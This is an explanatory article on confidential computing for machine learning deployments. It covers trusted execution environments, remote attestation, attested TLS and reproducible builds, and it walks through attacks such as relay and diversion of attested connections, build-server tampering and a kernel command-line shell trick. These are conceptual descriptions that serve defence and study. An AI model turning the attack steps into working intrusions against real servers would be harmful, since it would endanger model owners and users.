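# Confidential computing for machine learning models in automated deployment pipelines

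## What confidential computing protects, and where a model is exposed

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep a program's memory secret from whoever controls the machine it runs on. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory that the operating system and administrators cannot read or change, and the hardware lets an outsider verify which software it loaded there. Hospitals and banks use it to analyse records on computers they do not own. Since 2022, when Nvidia added support to its H100 graphics processors (GPUs), it has also been an option for large machine learning models.

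Most of a model's value is in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, is a file of about 140 GB. An owner without a data centre might rent GPU servers from a cloud company and deploy the model through a build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated system that turns committed source code into deployable software. Anyone who copies the file has more or less the whole product, and copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than two minutes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) once somebody has the weights. It also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

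### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Ordinary encryption works well for data at rest on a disk or in transit on a network, but it does not protect data in use, while a processor is working on it. This is because inference (running a model to get an answer) consists mostly of multiplying matrices of weights by numbers derived from the user's input, and the processor needs the unencrypted values to do that.

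The rented server fetches the 140 GB of encrypted weights, decrypts them in main memory and copies them to at least two H100 GPUs, since each holds only 80 GB. For a model of this kind, generating each token typically requires reading nearly all the weights, so the decrypted copy stays in memory for as long as the service runs. Anyone who controls the operating system's kernel, or the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones), can dump that memory to a file, however strong the disk encryption is.

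Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted numbers, so the server would not need to decrypt the weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that inference needs. Confidential computing is a weaker protection in which the server still decrypts the weights, but only inside hardware whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read.

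### Trusted execution environments

The isolated area is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The host is everything around it: the machine's operating system, its hypervisor and its administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a TEE must prevent even the host's kernel from accessing its memory. It must also disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which would let someone watch the program from outside, and be able to produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

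An example in Mike Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* shows why that last property matters. He imagines asking a colleague to run a program in a TEE because he does not trust the colleague, who then says it has been done. Bursell cannot rely on this assurance because it comes from the person he distrusts. The evidence has to come from the hardware, which takes a cryptographic hash of the software it loads (the measurement) and signs a statement containing that hash (the attestation report).

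A TEE is either an enclave, which holds one program or a stripped-down image, or a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), which is a complete virtual machine with its own operating system.

| Technology | Type | Available from | How it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Enclave | 2015 on PCs, 2021 on Intel's main server line | Protects a region inside a single process; Intel later dropped it from PC chips |
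| AMD SEV-SNP | Confidential VM | 2021 | Encrypts each VM's memory and stops the hypervisor from altering or remapping it |
| Intel TDX | Confidential VM | 2023 | Puts an Intel-signed software module between the hypervisor and the VM |
| Arm CCA | Confidential VM | 2021, as a processor design | Keeps VMs in separate "realms" that the hypervisor can schedule but not read |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Enclave | 2020 | Takes cores and memory from a customer's VM; the enclave's only link outside is a local channel to that VM |

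The choice between an enclave and a confidential VM depends on the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning every component that must work correctly for the protection to hold. An enclave can keep the TCB small but often requires rewriting the application. A confidential VM runs existing software unchanged, as Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* stresses, but it adds a whole operating system and its services to the TCB. A 70-billion-parameter model needs GPU drivers and many numerical libraries, so a confidential VM is much more convenient. None of the technologies in the table covers a GPU by itself.

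Amazon stays inside the TCB of Nitro Enclaves because its own hypervisor isolates the enclave and supplies the attestation report. The enclave protects a customer against its own administrators and against intruders in its own VM. For protection against Amazon, the customer relies on the Nitro system's design, which gives operators no access, on a contractual promise to that effect, and on an outside review by the security firm NCC Group. With SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP, the cloud company can fall outside the TCB, and the customer trusts Intel or AMD instead.

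### Who hides what from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to an inference service. The model owner, who trained or adapted the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from everyone else. The data owner, usually the end user, wants to hide prompts and answers in the same way. The service provider, which supplies the machines or sometimes sells inference as a finished service, wants to show the other two that it cannot see what they are doing.

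Protecting a model's weights and protecting users' prompts are separate features. A provider can decrypt users' traffic at the edge of its network and pass readable prompts into a TEE that protects only the weights. A TEE can also protect the prompts sent to a model whose weights anyone can download.

When a service protects both model weights and user prompts, one program handles everyone's secrets, so all the parties have to trust the same code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want each party to be able to audit it. They treat the program as a generic loader that contains no secrets, since anyone with the image could extract them. However, auditing the source code doesn't rule out changes by whoever compiles it. If the model owner compiles it, users cannot rule out an added line that logs their prompts, and if the provider does, the model owner cannot rule out one that leaks the weights.

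### The hostile host

The standard threat model assumes that the attacker controls every machine, network link and storage bucket outside the TEE, whether the attacker is an intruder, a bribed administrator or the provider itself. The stated aim is more modest than the marketing tends to be. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that Bursell directs, wants to make spying by a machine's operator no longer "economically or logically viable" while the program runs. This aim concerns what an attack would cost, so the amount of protection depends on who is attacking.

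Several things fall outside the promise:

- **The chip vendor.** Everyone has to trust it. Its keys stand behind the attestation reports, so a thief who obtained them could forge a report for a machine with no protection at all. Tampering during manufacture is out of scope too.
- **Availability.** The host controls the power supply and the scheduling. It can starve, stop or delete a TEE whenever it likes.
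- **Side channels.** A program can give away secrets through its timing, its use of the processor's cache or its pattern of memory accesses. Vendors block some of these channels and leave others to the programmer.
- **Physical attacks.** The line here is blurred. The Consortium counts some basic attacks as in scope, such as eavesdropping on the wires between processor and memory, and excludes invasive ones such as probing a chip under an electron microscope. Actual products often promise less. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force, note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

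Hardware enclaves are not generally tamper-proof against physical access, although RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a statement by the digital-asset custodian Vaultody that they are. RAND's own 2024 report contradicts that statement for GPUs. In practice, a model owner who rents servers is assuming that the host may attack through software but will not physically tamper with the hardware.

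Even within those limits, the hardware has had faults. Cyberus Technology reports 58 catalogued vulnerabilities in TDX and SEV-SNP up to mid-2024, 81% of which gave the host a route into the protected machine.

### From commit to serving

The 140 GB file reaches a GPU server at the end of a chain of steps, most of which run outside any TEE. The early steps handle code but no weights, so an attacker there has to plant something that will steal the weights later.

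When an engineer commits a change to the serving program, an attacker who controls the engineer's laptop or account can add a few lines that send the model's weights out through a channel the program already uses.

**Build.** A build server downloads tools and libraries and compiles the program. Malicious code added at this stage never appears in the source, so reviewing the source won't reveal it. Intruders attacked the software company SolarWinds this way in 2020, an incident that RAND lists among its precedents. Confidential computing tools have had the same weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build utilities for SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the network path could have replaced them.

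The pipeline packs the program into a container image with a base operating system, a language interpreter and machine learning libraries. The owner wrote almost none of this code. In December 2022 attackers inserted a malicious package into the dependencies of PyTorch, one of the most widely used of these libraries. RAND doubted that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so many other packages.

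The weights enter the pipeline through the **model registry**, a storage system that keeps the model's versions. The training team encrypts the weights before uploading them, and a key service releases the decryption key only under set conditions. A thief may find it easier to look for a readable copy left on the training cluster or in a backup. Otherwise, the thief can keep a copy of the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak, or take over the owner's cloud account and change the key service's conditions. Someone who can write to the registry can also replace the model with an altered one.

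**Deployment.** A scheduler starts the image on a rented server, and the image requests the key. An attacker who controls the server can instead start a modified image, the genuine image in debugging mode, or an old release with a known vulnerability.

During serving, the model's weights are in memory in readable form, and users' prompts arrive. A hostile host can try to read main memory, the GPUs' memory and the traffic between them.

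A TEE on its own addresses only the last of these stages. It runs a backdoored program the same way it runs a clean one, and it also hides the backdoor's activity from the host. Attestation helps with deployment because the measurement changes when the image does, but it cannot show whether the expected image was good in the first place. The owner needs evidence that traces the image back through the build to the commit to establish that.

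### RAND's security levels

How much of this protection an owner needs depends on who is likely to try to steal the model. RAND defined five security levels for model weights by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professional opportunists, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", which are states and state-backed groups able to mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

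Confidential computing enters at SL4, on three conditions:

1. The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE, and stored nowhere else, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that somebody specified and audited in advance. That code may decrypt the weights and run inference, and may output nothing except the model's response.

The example deployment would struggle to meet any of them. RAND observed in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the first, and the exclusion that Thiergart and colleagues found two years later suggests little has changed. The second rules out the usual arrangement, in which a key service outside the TEE sends the key in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take it to mean that the key service must run inside the TEE, which is awkward where an enclave has no permanent storage. Whether the deployment meets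 the third depends largely on how the owner runs the build pipeline.

Even with good TEEs, the example would probably fall short of SL4 on ordinary rented servers. SL4 also calls for a hardware limit on everything that leaves the protected machines, and RAND's illustrative figure is 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 140 GB model, that is 7 GB a year, or about 220 bytes per second, which is some 50 tokens of text per second shared among all users. A busy commercial service would exceed that immediately. RAND said the threshold needed more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are workable. RAND also suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation SL4 requires.

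SL5 keeps these requirements and adds a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, and constant inference time, so that response times don't leak information. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2024 definitions of the weight levels, renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, and adds a parallel scale for research know-how, which it describes as an extension of the old one. The new scale's fourth level calls for reproducible builds of key software, meaning that identical inputs give identical output, which is directly relevant to the pipeline.

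Views of the technology's maturity have shifted somewhat. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but RAND called it "not production-ready". Cyberus Technology summarises more than 40 interviews, in which the largest group of interviewees had run trials and rated the technology's readiness as medium. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents a 2026 agenda written with RAND, still places methods for getting confidential computing widely adopted among the field's most important unfinished work.

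The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what SL5 would require. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. (Their "Weight Enclaves" are air-gapped networks, each inside a single building, not enclaves in the sense used above.) They call for AI chips that can block the host's access by themselves, and find that Nvidia's Blackwell generation still depends on a TEE in the main processor for that. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and urges AI companies to approach chip makers now because hardware security features take years to develop.

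## How remote attestation shows what is running

The owner of the 70-billion-parameter model cannot inspect the rented server, so the owner's key service checks the server's attestation report before sending the decryption key. This procedure is called remote attestation.

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, an architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS) published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the main TEEs. The *attester* is the machine being checked, here the confidential VM on the GPU server. It collects claims about itself, such as the measurement, and the hardware signs them to form *evidence*, here the attestation report. The *verifier* checks the evidence. The *relying party*, which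 might be the key service or a user's app about to send a prompt, acts on the result.

RFC 9334 also describes two parties that supply information to the verifier. An endorser, such as AMD or Intel, vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider, which in the example is the owner's build pipeline, gives the verifier the measurements it should accept.

One program can be both verifier and relying party. If they are separate, either of two models can be used. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it to any relying party that requests it. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when thousands of users connect, but the signed result can go out of date.

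### Measured boot and the extend operation

In measured boot, each stage of start-up hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes go into a register that software cannot write to directly. Software can only extend it:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero. SEV-SNP and TDX both use SHA-384, which turns an input of any length into 48 bytes. Software that runs later can extend the register again, but it can't remove an earlier entry or choose the result.

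A SHA-384 hash is 96 hexadecimal digits long, so the example below replaces H with a simpler function, the remainder after division by 997, which always fits in three digits. Suppose the virtual firmware hashes to 412, the kernel to 058 and the kernel command line to 730.

| Component | Its hash | Old value ‖ hash | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 000 |
| Virtual firmware | 412 | 000412 | 412 |
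| Kernel | 058 | 412058 | 297 |
| Kernel command line | 730 | 297730 | 624 |

The owner records 624 as the reference value. If the kernel comes before the firmware, the register goes from 058 to 586 and ends at 494 instead. A plain sum of the three hashes would be the same in any order, so a verifier using it couldn't tell whether a system loaded its security policy before or after running outside programs.

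The kernel command line is a line of text options that Linux reads as it starts. It is easy to overlook because it isn't a program, but adding `init=/bin/sh` to it makes the kernel start a command shell with full privileges instead of the normal start-up program, on a console that the host controls. The firmware and kernel are unchanged, so without a measurement of the command line, the attacker would have a shell inside a TEE that passes every check. With that measurement, if the altered line hashes to 219, the register ends at 113 and the check fails.

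An attacker with a malicious kernel could defeat the toy hash by padding the command line with random text until the register came back to 624, which would take about a thousand attempts. With SHA-384, the same search would take around 2^384 attempts.

The comparison also shows only whether the measurement exactly matches the expected value. Rebuilding a kernel from the same source with a new timestamp changes the measurement completely, as does adding a backdoor, so a verifier cannot tell the two changes apart from the measurement alone.

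### What the platforms measure

On SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes the VM's initial memory page by page, including each page's address, into a single launch measurement that doesn't change after the VM starts. In a common setup, the initial memory holds the virtual firmware and a short table of hashes for the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. The firmware starts the kernel only if all three match the table, so the 48-byte launch measurement covers them as well as the firmware.

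The main disk is too large to load in advance, so a common solution is to put a hash that covers the whole disk into the command line and have the kernel check each block against it as it reads. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), which describes a tool that runs software builds inside TEEs, therefore counts application programs among the things a launch measurement covers. This is true only if whoever assembled the image set it up that way.

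TDX has five registers, and software can extend four of them while the VM is running. The usual division is as follows:

| Register | When it changes | What it usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Fixed before the VM starts | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | During boot | Firmware settings and virtual hardware layout |
| RTMR1 | During boot | Boot loader and kernel |
| RTMR2 | During boot | Kernel command line and initial file system |
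| RTMR3 | Whenever the software chooses | Anything the owner wants to record |

The VM supplies an event log, which lists the components and their hashes in order, because the final value of a run-time register does not show which components produced it. The verifier repeats the extend operations using the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. The log needs no separate signature because a false entry would produce a different result.

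With separate registers, an owner can approve a new kernel without changing the expected value for the firmware. SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers in hardware, but operators can add them in software by running a virtual security chip (a virtual TPM) in a more privileged layer inside the VM. The launch measurement covers that layer's code.

### The signed report

The program inside the TEE requests the report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own, which the hardware signs without interpreting them. An SEV-SNP report contains these main fields:

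| Field | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Compares it with the reference values |
| Policy | Refuses a VM that the host started with debugging allowed |
| Firmware versions | Refuses versions with known vulnerabilities |
| Platform information | Checks, for example, that the processor tested its memory modules at boot |
| Chip identifier | Can check that the machine is one it knows |
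| Free field (64 bytes) | Compares it with the value it expects for this request |
| Signature | Follows the certificates back to AMD |

The policy needs its own check because the genuine image has the same measurement whether debugging is on or off. The memory test is a recent addition, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes as AMD's response to an attack that used doctored memory modules.

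AMD derives the signing key from a secret in the chip's fuses, and the key is specific to that chip and its firmware version. A certificate for the key is linked through an intermediate certificate to AMD's root certificate, which the verifier obtained in advance. Intel's process has two steps. The processor first authenticates the report with a secret key that is only useful on the same machine. An Intel program called the quoting enclave then checks the report and signs it with a key whose signatures can be verified elsewhere. Ménétrey and colleagues describe this process for SGX, and TDX reuses it.

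A valid signature doesn't show when the processor made the report. An attacker could save a good report on Monday, restart the server with different software on Tuesday, and send the verifier Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the program puts it in the report's free field. A report containing that number cannot be older than the request.

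A report that passes all these checks shows only which software started on a genuine processor. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "identity, not behavior". The GPUs, which hold the weights during inference, need separate reports.

### What happens after launch

A launch measurement records only the state of the software at launch. If an attacker later exploits a bug with a malformed request and takes over the serving program, the next report is identical to the last one. The bug can be outside the owner's code. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point to run-time vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and in model files in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens them. An attacker who gets in can replace the weights or redirect requests to a smaller model.

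In the example deployment, the 140 GB of weights arrive after boot, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them. The serving program can hash the weights as it loads them and either extend RTMR3 with the hash or put it in the free field. This works as long as no one has altered or replaced the program since it started. An intruder who has done so can't erase an entry from RTMR3, but can stop adding new ones, or record the hash of one file and load another.

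Chantasantitam and colleagues try to close this gap with a system called EVOLVE. They start from "proof of execution", an idea from small embedded devices, in which the hardware's evidence is meant to show that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. In their main scenario, a provider runs several models in one confidential VM, and a customer wants to know that the model they asked for produced the answer.

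EVOLVE runs on TDX and works like this:

1. A modified compiler rewrites the application so that every write to memory outside the stack, and every call through a function pointer, goes through a small monitor.
2. The monitor sits in the VM's virtual firmware. The measurements taken at start-up cover both the monitor and the rewritten application.
3. The customer names a model and supplies an input. The monitor marks that model's code, plus any library it shares with other models, as the only code allowed to write to the output area.
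4. As the model runs, the monitor looks up where each write is going and which code made it. It blocks forbidden writes and records a violation.
5. The monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the report's free field and requests a report.

The flags stand for "started", "finished", "no forbidden write" and "no forbidden call". The customer rejects the answer unless all four equal 1. The application can't set them itself, because the monitor blocks any attempt to write to them.

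The researchers tested small decision-tree and neural-network classifiers on five public datasets, using an Intel server and a VM with 2 GB of memory. The average request took 1.07 times as long as without EVOLVE for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks, and the worst case was 3.73 times. Most of the slowdown comes from a fixed delay of about half a microsecond per monitored write, so models that do little arithmetic between writes slow down the most proportionally. No request slowed by more than 1.9 milliseconds. Builds took 15–18% longer. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware add far more overhead, which the paper puts at 518 to 4,200 times for training a simple logistic regression.

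The example model is nearly 5,000 times the size of the largest model in these tests, which took up 29 MB. It also needs GPUs, which EVOLVE doesn't support: the monitor cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, and Nvidia's drivers need an operating system kernel, whereas EVOLVE's applications run directly on the firmware. The formal proofs cover the monitor's individual checks but not the whole monitor. EVOLVE is therefore too early a design for an owner to deploy with a large language model, so the owner has to rely on the launch measurement and on the serving program's own record of what it loaded.

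### Attested TLS

A client needs to check both that the report is genuine and that its connection ends inside the TEE that produced the report. Without the second check, a hostile host could fetch a report from a real TEE and pass it to a client that is connected to an ordinary program on the host.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, starts each connection with a handshake in which the two sides agree on shared secret keys and the server signs the handshake with a private key to prove its identity. Attested TLS links the server's key to the report. The program in the TEE generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key (often combined with the nonce) in the free field, and requests a report. The client checks the report, checks that the hash matches the key the server is using, and checks the server's signature. If the private key has never left the TEE, only the TEE could have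 made that signature, so the connection must end inside it.

The client also needs to know which TEE it has reached. On an ordinary website, a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to the site's domain name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal, which both send the attestation report in place of that certificate. The client learns what software it has reached but not whose machine the software is on. Someone who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and every check still passes.

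This diversion attack is harmful mainly because not every TEE is secure. An attacker could buy one server, start the genuine image on it, and take their time breaking its protection with physical equipment. They could then divert other people's connections to that server, which would endanger every user of the software.

### Seven bindings and the relay attack

A second line of work concerns relay attacks, in which the attacker answers the client with a report from a different machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the protocol that already resists diversion. It describes seven values that a TEE could put in the free field when it sends its report during the handshake. ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, found a relay attack against all seven.

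| Contents of the free field | Systems that use it |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's Private Processing, before a revision |
| Nonce that the client sends for attestation | |
| "Early exporter", a value derived from the client's greeting | |
| Server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's revised specification |
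| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft IETF standard |

With only a nonce in the field, the attack is simple. The client connects to the attacker, who forwards the nonce to a genuine TEE and hands back the report it returns. If the field includes the public key, the attacker first needs the matching private key:

1. The attacker obtains the private key of a genuine server.
2. A client connects to the attacker's machine and sends a fresh nonce.
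3. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server and passes the nonce on. The server returns a fresh, valid report containing the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker gives the client this report and signs the client's handshake with the stolen key.

The client finds nothing wrong and sends its prompt, or its decryption key, to the attacker.

How serious this is depends on how likely the private key is to leak. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official record of the flaw in Cocos AI, an attacker must first steal the key, and could do so through physical access, side channels or transient execution attacks (which exploit a processor's speculative work). Ordinary TLS also fails if a server's private key leaks, but clients use attestation because they want more assurance than ordinary TLS gives them. Sardar (2026), in *Relay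 Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, says these designs add little security and give "a false sense of security".

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to guess a key without stealing it. A cloned VM may repeat its random numbers, and a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors made them return poorly random values while signalling success. Sardar and colleagues don't show that any attested TLS product generated a weak key in either of these ways.

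### Affected systems and replies

CVE-2026-33697 covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The researchers told the vendor in October 2025, and no patch was available when the record appeared in March 2026. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and acknowledges that none of the implementations tested reached even the weakest level of binding between the attestation report and the connection.

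The Consortium archived its vulnerable test project in July, and the draft IETF standard was withdrawn a day later. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast, its software for running containers in confidential VMs. Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its libraries to a different design the day after publishing its advisories. As of September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without formal methods and had missed the attack.

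In August, Cocos AI disclosed a more basic fault. On AMD hardware, its software could accept a report whose free field was empty or missing, so the choice of binding made no difference.

Sardar and colleagues list 14 published vulnerability entries against this kind of attestation. That number somewhat overstates the case, because three entries record the same Cocos AI flaw and one, for Contrast, concerns policies that fail to detect substituted container images. They also compare the Cocos AI flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.3 for BadRAM, the attack with doctored memory modules, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. That conclusion may be right, but the scores are poor evidence because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access.

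In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) accepts that the flaw exists but locates it in the link between the attestation report and the TLS connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing product, but he is right about the location because none of these attacks involves a forged report.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) disagrees more directly. It proposes that organisations vouch cryptographically for the machines they own. It argues that diversion is dangerous only when it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack, so proof of ownership would prevent it. It also argues that putting the server's certificate, not just a nonce, in the free field stops relay attacks. This contradicts the ProVerif results only if the server's private key can leak. *TEE Anchor* relies on a trustworthy owner to rule out physical attacks, but side channels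 and transient execution, the other routes in the vulnerability record, don't require physical access.

### Attesting after the handshake

A more robust fix is to fill the free field with a value that depends on the connection's own secrets. Once a TLS handshake is complete, both ends can derive a value called an exporter, which is different for every connection. In a relay attack there are two connections, one from the client to the attacker and one from the attacker to the genuine server. The genuine server's report contains the exporter for its connection to the attacker, but the client expects the exporter for its own connection, so it can detect the attack even if the attacker has stolen the signing key.

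During the handshake, the secrets that protect application data don't exist yet, so a report sent at that point cannot depend on them. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compares the possible timings:

| When the TEE signs its report | What has to change besides the application | Attacks found by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate authorities or similar bodies | Replay and diversion |
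| During the handshake | The TLS protocol | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

Sardar co-wrote the leading proposal for attestation after the handshake, so he isn't a neutral judge, but several vendors have accepted his attacks on the alternative. Usama (Sardar's middle name) and Tiru (2026) presented that proposal to the IETF in March. In their design, the free field contains a hash of the server's public key joined to an exporter value. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, the report travels in an "exported authenticator", an existing mechanism that lets one side prove something further over a TLS connection already open. The disadvantage is that the connection works before the client has seen the report, so the client's software has to hold back its data until the check succeeds.

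An IETF working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), is considering these proposals. Its charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that works with TLS 1.3 without changing its existing messages and lets the client demand fresh evidence for each connection. The server must also authenticate itself in the usual way, which addresses the lack of server identity that makes diversion attacks possible. The charter requires the group to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. According to Sardar, no earlier IETF working group had such a requirement.

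*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests individual connections without modifying the application, its TLS library or its certificates. The researchers tested it on confidential VMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon.

By late October 2026, the IETF group had adopted only a document on security goals and use cases. The rival protocol drafts, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, were still individual proposals.

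## Linking the attested program to its source code

A matching measurement shows that the server started the program the owner's pipeline produced, but not which source code the program was built from, because nobody can recover the source from a hash. If the owner publishes the source, users could read it to see whether the program logs their prompts, but they would still need evidence that this source produced the program on the server. The owner needs the same evidence, because an intruder on the build server could have altered the program before the pipeline recorded its measurement.

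### Tampered builds

SolarWinds sells network management software. In 2020, intruders on its build server replaced one source file with a malicious version during the build, so the company's own updates carried a backdoor to customers in industry and government. The source repository never changed. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Builds* that only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the tampering.

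The attack on XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, was discovered in 2024. It opened a way into vulnerable servers running OpenSSH, the standard remote login program. Projects like XZ often give packagers a source code archive to which a maintainer has added ready-made build files by hand. The attacker had become a maintainer, and the archive included a malicious build script that was not in the public repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would not have seen it.

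### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same inputs give bit-for-bit identical output on any machine. An outsider can then download the source, compile it with the same tools, compute the expected measurement, and compare it with the one in the attestation report. If the two match, the outsider doesn't need to trust the build server. For a confidential VM, this means rebuilding everything the measurement covers, including the firmware, the kernel and the initial file system.

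Most builds are not reproducible by default, usually for mundane reasons. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), a study of TEE software, lists most of the causes below.

| Cause | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler writes the date or time into the program | Use a fixed date |
| Build paths | The program contains the name of the folder it was compiled in | Have the compiler substitute a fixed name |
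| File order | Different file systems list the same folder in different orders, and the build follows that order | Sort the list first |
| Archive metadata | Packed files keep their owners and dates | Set these to fixed values |
| Compiler randomness | The compiler invents random identifiers | Supply a fixed seed |
| Signatures | Each signature contains a new random number | Sign after the build, where possible |

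None of these differences affects what the program does, but any of them changes the measurement completely.

Every dependency has to be reproducible too, including those that other people maintain. Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the share of its packages that failed to reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining ones are probably the hardest to fix. Reproducibility helps only if independent people rebuild the software and compare the results. These people need not be users, since a few skilled volunteers can publish the measurements they obtain.

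### How many deployments can outsiders check?

Wilde and colleagues collected 115 TEE deployments from a public list of open-source SGX projects and from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They tried to rebuild each deployment that published its source code and either a reference measurement or a finished program to compare the result with.

| Result | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
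| Published both source code and a reference | 27 |
| Compiled successfully | 25 |
| Matched the reference using public documentation alone | 7 |
| Matched after the developers supplied more information | 3 |

Outsiders could verify 10 of the 115. Of the other 105, 88 lacked the source code, the reference value or both. These included 59 that had published source code but no reference value to compare a rebuild with. Some of those 59 may have reproducible builds, and their developers could find out by publishing a reference value.

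Most of the failures among the 27 had mundane causes. The SGX version of CCF, a Microsoft framework behind one of Azure's services, matched only when the researchers compiled it in a folder with the same name as the one in Microsoft's pipeline. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, listed Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the researchers could match the official release only on Debian 11 with the exact dependencies and compiler settings the developers gave them.

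The design of a few projects made verification impossible. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, signs its SGX program with an undisclosed key and includes the signature in what the hardware measures. SGX versions of the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database generate a new certificate in every build, which also makes verification impossible. The researchers never found out why 11 of the 17 projects that failed to reproduce did so, because nobody replied to them.

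The choice of build tool seems to matter more for reproducibility than the choice of hardware. Nix, Bazel and Yocto make developers fix the exact version of each input. Three of the seven commercial projects that used one of these tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no stated build system. These numbers are small, but the association is statistically significant across the four groups of tools the researchers compared. They found no significant difference between SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX.

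They also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them academics. Only one prioritised reproducibility and held back releases that failed to reproduce, while eight gave it little or no priority. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat the results of a published experiment. At another maintainer's project, one full-time employee solved the problem in five or six weeks, which is not much time for a company whose product depends on attestation. The maintainer who prioritised reproducibility said that customers lose interest when they learn what verification involves, and are content to have "a checkbox".

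In the survey, 4 of 15 SEV-SNP deployments were reproducible, compared with 6 of 95 for SGX. The SGX result is poor partly because that group includes 30 academic prototypes. The survey suggests that confidential VMs can be reproduced, although one interviewee thought they contain so much software that this is virtually impossible. The example deployment would still be harder to reproduce than most of those surveyed, because its image contains GPU drivers and machine learning libraries with very many dependencies.

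### Attested builds

An owner who can't make the build reproducible can run it inside a TEE instead. The hardware then signs a statement that a known builder produced a particular file from a particular version of the source. Verifiers check the signature and compare a few hashes, without compiling anything.

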